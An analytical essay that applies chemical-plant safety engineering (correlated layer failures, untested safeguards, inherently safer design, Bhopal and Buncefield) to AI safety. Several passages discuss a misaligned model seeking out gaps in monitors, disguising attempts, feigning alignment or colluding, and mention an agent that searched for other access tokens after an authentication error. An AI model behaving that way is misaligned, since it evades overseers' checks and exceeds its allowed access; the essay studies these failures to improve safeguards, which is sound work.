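Layers can also fail together without having any defect in common, simply because some attempts are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose each of two checks misses 5% of ordinary attempts and 55% of well-disguised ones, and a tenth of attempts are well disguised. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if the checks fail independently within each group, the chance that both miss is

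0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 0.033

This is more than three times the 0.01 that comes from multiplying the overall rates. The chance that two equally good checks both miss is the square of their overall miss rate plus the variance of that rate across attempts, so their misses overlap more when attempts vary more in difficulty. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap between judges came from difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so it is unclear how much developers could gain by making the judges less alike.

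### Safeguards that fail silently

A safeguard can also stop working long before anyone needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a hidden failure may last until the next test or real demand. An AI monitor could fail this way if a software update stopped the agent's logs from reaching it. It would then raise no alarms, just as it would if the agent were behaving well.

If a safeguard fails silently at a constant rate λ, the chance that it is broken at time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the time T between tests gives its probability of failure on demand:

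average failure probability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, this is approximately λT/2, because a safeguard that fails between two tests does so, on average, about halfway through the interval and stays broken until the next test.

If a safeguard fails at a rate of 0.1 a year and people test it every year, the chance that it is broken averages about 5%. If they test it every five years, the average is 21% (the approximation, half the failure rate times the test interval, gives 25%), and the chance reaches 39% just before the test. If nobody tests it, the chance keeps rising towards 100%.

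A rating of 0.05 describes the safeguard together with its yearly tests. If an organisation lets the tests lapse, the safeguard gets worse even if the device and software stay the same. Missed tests do more damage when several layers depend on them. If two such layers are tested on the same day, testing them every five years instead of every year raises the chance that both are broken from about 0.003 to 0.058, roughly a 19-fold increase.

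The test schedule alone can make two layers more likely to be broken at the same time. If they are always tested on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Vatn shows that the average chance of both being broken is then about (λT)²/3, higher than the (λT)²/4 that comes from multiplying their separate averages. Testing one layer halfway between tests of the other lowers the average to 5(λT)²/24, which is 38% lower than with same-day testing, without extra tests.

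These formulas assume that a test finds every fault and that repair makes the safeguard as good as new. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI safeguards, because testers make only the attempts they think of. The rate λ is also unlikely to stay constant. A monitor that was good enough for one model may be inadequate for its successor from the first day, so it makes sense to test again whenever the model changes, even if no scheduled test is due.

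### Failure given an attempt

The engineers' term "probability of failure on demand" is slightly misleading, as Vatn explains. It means the chance that the safeguard is broken at a particular moment, whether or not anything demands it then. In a chemical plant this usually makes little difference. Pressure does not rise in a tank because the relief valve is stuck, so the valve is about as likely to be broken when the pressure rises as at any other time. (A fire that damages the valve and heats the tank would be an exception.)

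A capable misaligned model, unlike a chemical, might look for gaps in its safeguards. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and all its safeguards are down during one of them. A model that attempts harm during ten tasks chosen at random has a one in 100 chance of succeeding. A model that can recognise the gap might make only one attempt, during that task, and succeed. Counting attempts would make the second model look safer, even though it is 100 times as likely to do harm.

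A model can get past safeguards more often even if none of them breaks. In the example of the two checks that each miss 55% of well-disguised attempts, a model that disguised every attempt well would get past both about 30% of the time, compared with 3% for the original mix of attempts. Random testing would still give the 3% figure, because it would sample mostly ordinary attempts.

An outside attacker who tries many wordings of a prompt injection is searching in the same way, even if the model is aligned. No one in Yang's experiment adapted to the checks, and Yang warns against treating a good result as evidence of protection from an attacker who does.

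How far this raises the chance of failure depends on whether the model can tell which safeguards are working. A wrong guess may expose it, and keeping some checks secret or applying them at random makes guessing harder. Access limits that meet Anderson's requirements leave fewer weaknesses to find. For safeguards that depend on detecting suspicious behavior, the relevant failure rate is the one measured by a red team that deliberately targets their weaknesses. Leike warned that even this rate may be too low.

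Alignment and containment therefore each affect both parts of the formula. A model that makes only honest mistakes doesn't look for gaps in the safeguards, so training that removed hostile aims would reduce the number of attempts and make the remaining ones easier to stop. Strong safeguards might also discourage a model from trying, as in Carlsmith's account of how a model weighs its options. A laboratory that measured each part separately and multiplied the results could be badly wrong in either direction.

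### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Developers can use several alignment techniques as well as several safeguards, in the hope that one will succeed where another fails. Dung and Mai examined how realistic this hope is for seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from another model, which follows written principles.
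- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the imperfect judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will surpass the supervisor.
- Debate makes two models argue opposite sides of a question and rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person break a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do. Developers train a stronger model on the combined result, and then repeat the process.
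- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- Scientist AI is Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They compared these against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. A technique may be more expensive, or reduce performance more, than developers will accept. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or several AI systems may collude. Further training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. Judging work may be hardly easier than doing it. A model may also generalise badly, behaving well only in situations like those it met in training.

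Dung and Mai judged each of the 49 combinations from published research and their own reasoning about how the technique works, not from experiments. For example, they argue that RLHF would fail for extremely capable models because people cannot reliably rate work they don't understand. They think collusion between AIs is not a problem for RLHF, because the ratings come from people. They expect debate to work better than RLHF for very capable models, but doubt that it would always work, since gorillas could not judge a debate between humans. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable, and "unclear" marks cases that they leave open or where their discussion and their own summary table disagree.

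| Technique | High cost | Capability growth | Early pretence | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
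| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | unclear | unclear | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into how developers already train models, but they share five weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but cost much more. Bad generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

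They recommend that researchers prioritise techniques whose failures differ from those of the leading ones, even if some are less reliable individually. Debate and representation engineering are a promising combination because each covers most of the other's weaknesses, except bad generalisation, which affects both. The paper's closing discussion leaves out bad generalisation when it lists the weaknesses of representation engineering. They also want more research on how models generalise from alignment training. As private laboratories probably won't pay for Scientist AI, they suggest that publicly funded projects develop it, and they call for political action to make developers more willing to accept the cost of safety. If the available techniques turn out to fail together, they think developers should proceed more cautiously with potentially catastrophic systems.

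The table helps identify shared weaknesses, but it can't be used to calculate a β. Two techniques with the same weakness could both fail under some condition, but they won't necessarily. The seven conditions are also unlikely to be equally probable, so counting them is a poor way to measure a technique's safety. And alignment techniques aren't layers in quite the way that valves are, because applying three of them to one model still produces one set of dispositions, and later training might undo the effect of earlier training. The conclusion about the three cheap techniques seems the most secure, because they all adjust a similar model in similar ways and depend on someone's ability to judge its outputs.

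Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and other forms of containment, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently from alignment techniques. Their analysis therefore doesn't show whether containment fails in the same ways as alignment. That probably depends on the kind of containment. If a model's account lacks permission to delete a database, the command will fail however badly the model's training has generalised and however well it pretends to be aligned. A sudden jump in capability is more worrying because it could defeat both the training and these limits. An AI monitor has more in common with the model it watches, especially if developers trained both by the same methods. A flaw in those methods could lead the model to attempt harm and the monitor to let it through.

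## Removing hazards or adding safeguards in the chemical industry

Extra safeguards add less and less protection when they share causes of failure, and people must keep testing each one for as long as it is in use. Chemical engineers have dealt with both problems for decades, and some concluded that designers should put less effort into guarding against hazards and more into avoiding them.

Their argument took shape after an explosion in June 1974 at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. A badly engineered bypass pipe gave way and released hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, which formed a vapour cloud that exploded. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, call the bypass the principal cause. They add that the damage would have been much less severe if the plant had held less cyclohexane, if the liquid had not been above its normal boiling point, or if the control room had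 been further away.

Trevor Kletz explained in *Inherently Safer Plants* that plants of this type held so much liquid because each pass through the reactors converted only a small part of the raw material. The rest went round repeatedly, getting what Kletz called "free rides". This low conversion made the process both inefficient and hazardous, so a reaction that converted more on each pass would have made the plant cheaper and safer.

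Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, set out the approach engineers now call inherently safer design in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", published in 1978. Dennis Hendershot, a chemical engineer, quotes from it in the magazine CEP (2012). Kletz wrote that designers had usually accepted whatever quantity of hazardous material a design called for, without conscious thought. He wanted designers of new plants to make a small quantity one of their aims. He did not want to ban large quantities, which he thought good operators could control where they were essential.

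### Ways to remove or shrink a hazard

Engineers group the methods slightly differently. The names below follow a British list in Graeme Ellis's *Making Facilities Safer by Design* (2014), and the examples come from Kletz and from Hendershot's *Inherently Safer Design* (2004).

- **Eliminate.** In the early Solvay process for making sodium carbonate, workers opened a manhole at the top of each column to tip in solid lime, and ammonia vapour could escape. Ludwig Mond suggested pumping the lime in as a liquid, so nobody had to open the column.
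- **Substitute.** One way to purify helium is to pass it over very cold carbon. If the helium contains too much oxygen, the carbon soaks it up and the mixture can explode. Silica gel works less well but cannot burn.
- **Minimise.** A European company stored many tonnes of phosgene, a toxic gas, between the process that made it and the process that used it. It built a new unit that makes phosgene on demand and feeds it straight to the user, with no storage in between.
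- **Moderate.** Another plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water. This shortened the distance that a dangerous cloud could travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten.
- **Simplify.** Two valves stood on different floors, so it took two people to operate them. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding.

These changes differ in how permanent they are. CEP describes an inherent change as so basic to the design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process. Silica gel in the helium purifier meets this test. A rule that operators should keep a large tank only half full does not, because they can fill it again, so a smaller tank is more dependable. Sandia National Laboratories (2012) noted in a course that storing less material requires administrative control.

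### The order of preference

Hendershot sorts protective measures into four kinds. Inherent measures remove a hazard or shrink it until its effects are tolerable. Passive measures, such as a wall around a tank, leave the hazard in place but work without sensors or moving parts. Active measures, such as automatic shut-offs, must detect a problem and respond to it. Procedural measures depend on people following rules. This order usually, but not always, runs from most to least reliable, and most plants need a mixture of the four.

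An accident that Hendershot describes shows the four kinds applied to one hazard. One Friday night, operators at a chemical plant moved waste through a steam-heated pipe and left the pipe full, as the plant's procedures had required for more than 20 years. Early on Saturday the pipe burst. Nobody was in the building. Laboratory work showed that the waste could break down violently if it contained water and became hot enough, which nobody had known. The controller on the steam supply had failed, and for the first time the plant had enough water, enough heat and a closed pipe at the same time.

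The company's inherent measure was to keep water out of the equipment wherever it could. It found no passive measure that suited the existing plant, but noted that stronger vessels might be feasible when it replaced the old ones. Its active measures included automatic shut-offs for the steam and larger relief devices, which let pressure out before a vessel bursts. Its procedural measure was to have operators empty heated pipes after each transfer. Keeping water out meant that the company had to dispose of watery waste it used to recycle.

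Kletz objected to treating passive protection as inherently safe, as people sometimes do. He pointed out that fire insulation is passive but can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A material that does not burn is inherently safer because it needs no insulation.

### A stronger vessel or a trip and a relief valve

Ellis compares two ways of protecting a heated vessel. If the temperature control fails, the contents will heat up towards the temperature of the heating medium, and the pressure will rise. The traditional design uses a vessel strong enough for normal operation and adds a trip, which shuts off the heating when the contents get too hot, and a relief system large enough to release vapour as fast as the contents can produce it. The alternative is a vessel strong enough to hold the contents at the full temperature of the heating medium.

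The stronger vessel costs more to buy because it needs thicker plates, but the traditional design needs extra equipment that staff have to maintain for the life of the plant. Ellis thinks the stronger vessel can be cheaper overall, although perhaps not for large storage vessels.

The protection these safeguards give depends heavily on how often staff test them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the temperature control fails once every ten years, and that the trip and the relief valve each develop hidden faults at a rate of 0.1 a year. If staff test both on the same day every year, the chance that both are broken at a given moment averages about 0.003, as in the earlier calculation for two layers. The pressure would then exceed what the vessel can hold about once in 3,000 years. If staff test them only every five years, the chance rises to 0.058, and the pressure would exceed the limit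 about once in 170 years. The stronger vessel's protection doesn't depend on these tests, although someone still has to inspect it for corrosion.

It depends on knowing the highest pressure that could occur. In Ellis's example, the pressure is limited because the contents cannot get hotter than the medium heating them. A reaction that produces its own heat may have no such limit. Murphy and Ackroyd describe an explosion in 2007 at T2 Laboratories in Florida that killed four people. The vessel normally ran at 50 pounds per square inch. Its relief disc was set to burst at 400, and its rating was 600. An unexpected second reaction raised the pressure so fast that relief came too late. At the rate investigators measured, the pressure would have climbed from 400 to 600 in less than half a second.

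The vessel exploded with the energy of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. Murphy and Ackroyd note that it would have released less energy if it had burst at a lower pressure. Extra strength helps only if the vessel can withstand the worst case; otherwise it makes the explosion bigger.

Engineers disagree about what to call the stronger vessel. Ellis lists it as elimination, while Hendershot in 2004 gave a similar vessel as an example of passive protection. By 2012 Hendershot thought the label was unimportant as long as the design was appropriate. That seems right, since it matters much more whether the protection depends on something working at the critical moment and whether anyone really knows the worst case.

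### Arguments against removing hazards as a general rule

A company that removes a hazard from its own site may only move it somewhere else. It could pay another firm to make a dangerous chemical it used to make itself, which would shift the risk from its own neighbours to the other firm's. In a definition prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2010, engineers therefore told designers to consider whether risk is passing from one population to another. Sandia gives the smaller example of supplying a gas from many small cylinders instead of one large one. This limits the size of a leak, but workers have to connect and disconnect cylinders much more often, and they might cause a leak each time.

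Removing one hazard can introduce another. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, or sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons to avoid these hazards, but decades later they had to phase them out because of the environmental damage they caused. Hendershot says that a design can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, so designers have to reassess the whole system after every change. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable, but in amounts as small as 120 grams.

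Existing plants are expensive to change. Many oil refineries use hydrogen fluoride, an extremely toxic chemical, to make high-octane petrol, although safer processes exist. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a refinery's hydrogen fluoride unit. Companies may also reject safer designs that would save money. Kletz described a compact rotating device called Higee that could halve the cost of distillation equipment while holding much less liquid. Few companies bought it, because operating managers doubted that rotating machinery would be reliable, and distillation equipment was too small a part of a project's total cost for the savings to justify risking a delay.

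Reducing the hazards in an existing plant can still be profitable. Dow Chemical bought a plant in Portugal that made and used phosgene, and decided the risk was too high. According to Sandia's account, Dow cut the largest single quantity of hazardous material from 50 tonnes to one. It also switched a chlorine pipeline from liquid to gas, which reduced the chlorine in it by 90%. The investment returned 46%. This is only one case, and companies are more likely to publicise their successes.

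Sometimes the property that makes a substance dangerous also makes it useful. Petrol, for example, has to burn to work as fuel. Hendershot argues that a refinery can still reduce the danger by holding less petrol at a time and using simpler equipment. Holding less limits how much can burn, but the remaining petrol is still flammable, so a refinery will always need safeguards.

A design with good safeguards can carry less risk than one with fewer hazards, if people keep paying for the safeguards and maintaining them. Sandia's course includes the question of whether it is inherently safer to cross a country by land or by air, and which has the lower risk. Flying involves great height and speed, large amounts of fuel and air too thin to breathe, but it is still the less risky way to travel because the industry guards against these hazards extremely well.

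Kletz accepted most of these limits and called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". He claimed that designers could remove hazards more often than they thought. Hendershot adds that nobody will remove a hazard if nobody asks whether it is necessary. The objections count against a rule that always requires removal, but they give little reason not to ask.

### What regulators have required

Most regulation requires companies to consider safer designs but does not dictate which to choose. The European Union's Seveso Directive, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, requires operators to show that they have taken all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. Under official guidance from 2005, they should consider inherent safety first when feasible. British guidance advises against comparing designs on construction cost alone, because this can favor less safe ones.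 In the United States, New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California require high-risk plants to review inherently safer options.

A 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, in Contra Costa County, shows how a known hazard can be overlooked. A carbon steel pipe had thinned through sulfidation corrosion, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil attack the metal. The pipe ruptured, and a cloud of vapour surrounded 19 people, who narrowly escaped before the vapour ignited.

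According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2013 interim report, which Ellis quotes, Chevron knew about this kind of corrosion and knew that better steel would resist it, but the team analysing the hazards of that process had not recognised the danger. The board said that upgrading the metal may be a high-ranking inherently safer choice. It found some good examples of inherent safety at Chevron, but no "documented, thorough analysis of the proposed inherently safer solutions". Replacing the pipe with better steel would have been simple compared with redesigning a refinery, but Chevron did not decide to do it, despite what it knew.

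At the national level, the EPA required some industries to analyse safer technologies in 2017, dropped the requirement in 2019, and restored it in 2024 for oil refining and chemical manufacturing. Plants with a recent accident, plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, and refineries using hydrogen fluoride also had to assess whether inherently safer options were practicable and adopt at least one protective measure. The measure could be passive, or a combination of active and procedural measures that protected people equally well, so the rule did not require plants to remove a hazard. Companies had until May 2027 to comply.

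In February 2026, the EPA proposed to withdraw most of this. Under its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), only new processes would need the analysis. E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs* reports that the change would exempt some 1,500 existing plants. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the agency received about 31,000 comments and a final rule is expected in late 2026. In late September, *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, which is campaigning against the change, still described it as a proposal.

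The EPA's main argument is about cost. The measures would cost about $169 million a year to implement, while accidents at the affected plants cost an average of $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The measures would therefore have to prevent about 60% of those losses to pay for themselves, or 75% including the cost of the analyses. The agency knows of no data suggesting they would. It also argues that layered safeguards may protect people as well as some safer technologies do, that changes can introduce new hazards, and that owners know their own plants best.

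The calculation is less decisive than it looks because it leaves out harms that the EPA could not price, and because a few large accidents dominate the losses. Among 43 refineries using hydrogen fluoride, six accounted for 89% of the accident costs. The EPA takes this as a sign that most refineries manage the risk well. It could also mean that large losses are rare and fall on a few plants that nobody can identify in advance. If so, ten years is too short a period to estimate the long-run average reliably, and one catastrophe in the next ten could change the result.

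### Whether the requirements have reduced accidents

In 2019 the EPA found that places with similar requirements did not have lower accident rates than the country overall. It later decided that New Jersey's figures could not support a conclusion, because the relevant industries there had only zero to two accidents a year. If a state averages ten accidents a decade, chance alone will often move the total up or down by three, so a policy that prevented 30% of accidents would be very hard to detect.

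Accident counts are also a poor test of inherently safer design, because much of it aims to make the worst accident smaller. A plant that cuts its stock of phosgene from 50 tonnes to one may have as many leaks as before, and a simple count would show no benefit.

The national trend does not settle the question either. Reportable accidents at EPA-regulated facilities fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, which the agency cites as evidence that existing safety programmes work. But *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people have risen by nearly 50% in recent years. The two figures cover different kinds of accident and possibly different years, so both could be right. In any case, the 2024 requirements had not taken effect in any of the years the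 EPA counted.

The case for inherently safer design rests mostly on physical reasoning and examples from individual plants. The physical reasoning is very strong, because a plant that contains no phosgene cannot leak it. There is much less evidence that requiring companies to look for safer designs leads them to adopt good ones.

### Where the hazard lies in an AI system

Engineers can usually identify the hazard in a chemical plant, but the hazard in an AI system is less obvious. There are two reasonable views of what it is. On one, alignment removes the hazard and containment is an added safeguard, while the other reverses these roles.

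| | If the hazard is a bad disposition | If the hazard is capability and access |
|---|---|---|
| What removes it | Alignment | Withholding abilities or access |
| What guards it | Containment | Trained good behaviour |

Treating a bad disposition as the hazard explains why many researchers would rather align a model than contain it. An aligned model would be like a solvent that doesn't burn. Developers could use it widely without surrounding it with safeguards that they had to strengthen each time they built a more capable model. This is close to Leike's reason for preferring a model that people can trust.

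An agent without a bad disposition can still do harm through a mistake or a prompt injection. The comparison with a solvent also makes alignment sound easier to confirm than it is, because an engineer can check that a tank is empty, while developers can only infer a model's dispositions from its behavior.

A trained disposition also differs from a safe solvent because it has to produce the right action in each new situation, which often means recognising the danger first. This makes it more like an automatic shut-off, or even a well-trained operator, and Hendershot ranks procedural measures such as operator training last. People who favour alignment could reply that a model with good aims has no harmful tendencies to restrain, so it needs no safeguards. That may be true of some models, but good aims would not prevent honest mistakes.

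Engineers define a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, regardless of what sets it off, so treating capability and access as the hazard fits their definition better. It also covers mistakes, hidden instructions and bad aims alike. Sandia adds a security version of Kletz's slogan, that what you don't have can't be stolen or deliberately released, and the same applies to an agent's passwords. As with the stronger vessel, the worst case no longer depends on something working at the right moment.

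This approach has the same problem with agents as with petrol, because the access that makes an agent dangerous, such as access to shared branches, is often what makes it useful. Designers can reduce the amount of access, as Kletz did with the quantity of chemicals, perhaps by giving the agent one repository for one task. They can also withhold some abilities or knowledge from the model itself. But the risk may move elsewhere. A user who finds the agent too restricted might switch to one with fewer limits, or might mistakenly approve one of many small requests, much as a worker might mishandle one of many small cylinders.

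The comparison also leaves out that an agent can look for another way to get access, whereas phosgene stays gone once a company removes it. The agent in Anthropic's log that hit an authentication error searched for other access tokens. Taking away a permission also often blocks access to the hazard without removing it, since the shared branches are still there and an administrator can quickly restore the permission. By CEP's test, giving the agent a separate copy of the repository with no connection to the server would be more inherent. People could then inspect its changes before copying any to the server.

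For most harm that agents could do today, it seems better to treat their capabilities and access as the hazard than their dispositions. Developers can check what an agent is able to reach more easily than they can check its dispositions, and unnecessary access adds risk without any benefit. After developers remove it, agents still have the access their tasks require. The more developers want agents to do, the more access agents need, and the more safety depends on alignment.

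### Whether engineering methods carry over

Both answers assume that AI developers can borrow from established engineering. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes doubts that they can do so directly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. He was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a serious mistake to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields and wanted developers to write hundreds of pages specifying how their systems should behave.

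From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that would fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they understood each device well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They could compare those predictions with large amounts of test data, so a mismatch could reveal something they had overlooked.

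AGI does not meet the first condition. Suppose a company asks an AI to found and run an innovative business, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could write down in advance what it should do each day, because much of its value would come from ideas that nobody has had yet. Developers might instead list what it must not do, but Byrnes argues that a capable AI following the letter of such a list would find loopholes, and that if it reliably followed the spirit, one instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages.

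Byrnes still considers the engineers' methods the bare minimum for building something that has to work the first time. The spacecraft instrument had to work the first time it reached the Sun, and an AGI would have to behave well the first time it had the opportunity to seize power irreversibly. Any specification would probably have to describe the AI's motivation rather than its individual actions, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write or check one.

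Several readers thought Byrnes had set the target too high. One suggested making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Without a deep understanding of the car, nobody can predict the second result from the first. Another reader pointed out that a company would run a data centre of AIs, which could check each other even if a few misbehaved. Such checks might catch occasional errors, but copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, as the experiment with AI judges suggests.

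A third reader mentioned the safety methods of Nancy Leveson, the computer scientist who helped run the original experiment on independently written programs. Engineers using these methods list the outcomes they want to prevent, rather than everything a system should do, and then list the conditions in which something beyond their control could cause those outcomes. If lightning must never strike a device, they design the system so that the device is never outside in a thunderstorm.

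This seems the most useful reply for the limits around a model. To protect a production database, engineers need to know every route by which an agent could reach it. That is a much smaller problem than predicting what the agent will think of next, although an able enough agent might find a route they missed. The method is less useful for the model's dispositions, because an engineer can observe "outside in a thunderstorm", but nobody can describe as clearly the conditions in which a trained model would act harmfully.

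## Accident investigations and field data on how safeguards decay

One argument for removing hazards is that the safeguards companies rely on instead can decay. Ellis writes that relying on many layers of safeguards can make people complacent, and that in many accidents the controls had eroded over time. In *Rethink your approach to process safety* (Chemical Processing, 2007), Hendershot explained that equipment and people sometimes fail, and that they fail more often if the systems for maintaining equipment and training staff deteriorate. He thought that keeping those systems going for the whole life of a plant might be the industry's biggest safety challenge. Two well-documented accidents show how safeguards can decay.

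### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC) overheated at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. MIC is a highly toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. Water had got into the tank, which held 41 tonnes of MIC, and the resulting pressure forced open a safety valve. Gas escaped over the city for about two hours while people slept. IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000.

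People still disagree about how the water got in. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) describes four theories. The official Indian study blamed workers who were washing a filter more than 100 metres away and had not put in a metal plate to seal off the pipe. A study that Union Carbide commissioned blamed sabotage by an employee. Whatever the cause, the plant had several safeguards that should have limited the harm.

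The dates below come mainly from Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which summarises Union Carbide's own investigation. Most of the design limits come from Ayres and Rohatgi's *Bhopal* (1987).

| Safeguard | Condition that night | Since when | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration, to keep the MIC near 0°C | Off, with the tank at 15–20°C | June 1984 | Slowed the reaction and given operators time |
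| High-temperature alarm | Disconnected | June 1984 | Given an early warning |
| Scrubber, to neutralise gas with caustic soda | On standby, with a manual start | 23 October | Neutralised part of the release |
| Flare, to burn off gas | Out of service, with a section of pipe missing | One to three months earlier (accounts differ) | Disputed |
| Spare tank | Nearly empty, but nobody opened the valve to it | Not applicable | Taken some of the MIC |
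| Water curtain, to absorb escaping gas | Too low | Original design | Reached 12–15 metres, when the gas came out at 33 |
| Public siren | Sounded for five minutes, then off until 2.30 a.m. | Not applicable | Warned the neighbours earlier |

Managers had apparently switched off the refrigeration to save electricity. One of the reactions that can heat MIC runs up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C, according to Ayres and Rohatgi, so a warm tank left much less time to respond.

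Switching off the refrigeration also made the temperature alarm useless. In CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010), a campaigner quotes the plant's manual, which told staff to keep the tank below 5°C and set the alarm at 11°C. Once the tank was always warmer than that, the alarm would have sounded whether or not there was a dangerous reaction. Staff disconnected it and never reset it to a higher temperature. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the loss of refrigeration as a modification of the plant in *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*. A proper review of that modification would have had to cover what else depended on a cold tank.

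The scrubber went on standby the day the plant stopped making MIC. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, staff did not recognise that a hazard remained after production ended, although the tanks were still full of MIC. When the gas began to escape, a supervisor started the scrubber's pumps, but the meter showed no flow. The caustic soda in the scrubber was warm the next morning. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) takes this as a sign that the soda had neutralised some of the gas.

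The scrubber could not have neutralised all the escaping MIC. CounterPunch gives its capacity as 21,000 pounds an hour, or about 9.5 tonnes, and Ayres and Rohatgi give about eight tonnes. If 41 tonnes escaped in two hours, the average flow was about 20 tonnes an hour. Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that a third of the MIC turned solid inside the tank, but that still leaves about 14 tonnes an hour. They also think lighting the flare would have caused a violent explosion, whereas Macleod thinks a working flare could have greatly reduced the harm.

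Decay explains only part of the disaster. The designers had not planned for a release this large, and even with perfect maintenance, the scrubber would have been too small and the water curtain too low. The loss of refrigeration was probably the most serious, because refrigeration worked before any gas escaped and so did not have to match the size of the release.

Faulty instruments made the remaining safeguards less useful. The gauge on the spare tank showed about 20% full when the tank was nearly empty, which is reportedly why nobody used the tank. The night shift noticed high pressure in the main tank at 11 p.m. but assumed the instrument was wrong. Loss Prevention Bulletin adds that the reading was still within normal limits, and that nobody seems to have considered how quickly the pressure had risen.

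Outsiders had noticed some of the problems. In 1982 three experts from Union Carbide reported leaking valves and found that workers were cleaning filters without sealing off the pipes. The plant's manager later said that staff had dealt with every recommendation, a claim Ayres and Rohatgi consider much too optimistic. The state's 15 inspectors, who were responsible for 8,000 factories, regarded this plant as a model of safety.

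### Buncefield, 2005

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The vapour exploded and started a fire that lasted five days. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates sites with major hazards.

The tank had a gauge that sent the petrol level to a display in the control room, and a separate switch that was meant to stop the flow if the level rose too high. At 3.05 a.m. the gauge stuck while the tank was still filling. The gauge's three alarms were set at different heights but relied on the same reading, so none sounded. The switch did not work either. Petrol began to spill at 5.37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time of the explosion, shortly after six.

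The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in a contractor. Nobody found out why it kept sticking. Because each repair was quick, staff often did not record the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. According to a later article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, staff had given up logging the regular faults.

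The switch failed because of the way people tested it. A lever on top had three positions. Raising it imitated a full tank, so that staff could check the alarm, and the horizontal position was for normal operation. The lower position was useful only on tanks where this model detected a low level. On this tank, it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer had not explained this to the contractor, whose staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering. They left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it.

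A test could therefore show that the switch worked and then leave it disabled. More frequent tests normally make a safeguard more reliable, but at Buncefield each test was another chance to disable the switch. HSE warned other sites about this in its *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever going below horizontal, so nobody has to remember the padlock.

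The regulators also found that the site relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Managers never considered the two problems together. In 2004 they had kept the tank in use for about three months after learning that its previous switch was broken. Another busy petrol tank had gone at least nine months without a switch.

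Supervisors were overworked. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and some supervisors worked 84 hours in seven days. They did not control two of the three pipelines that filled the tanks. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one of them rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. But they had resisted the hiring of another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay.

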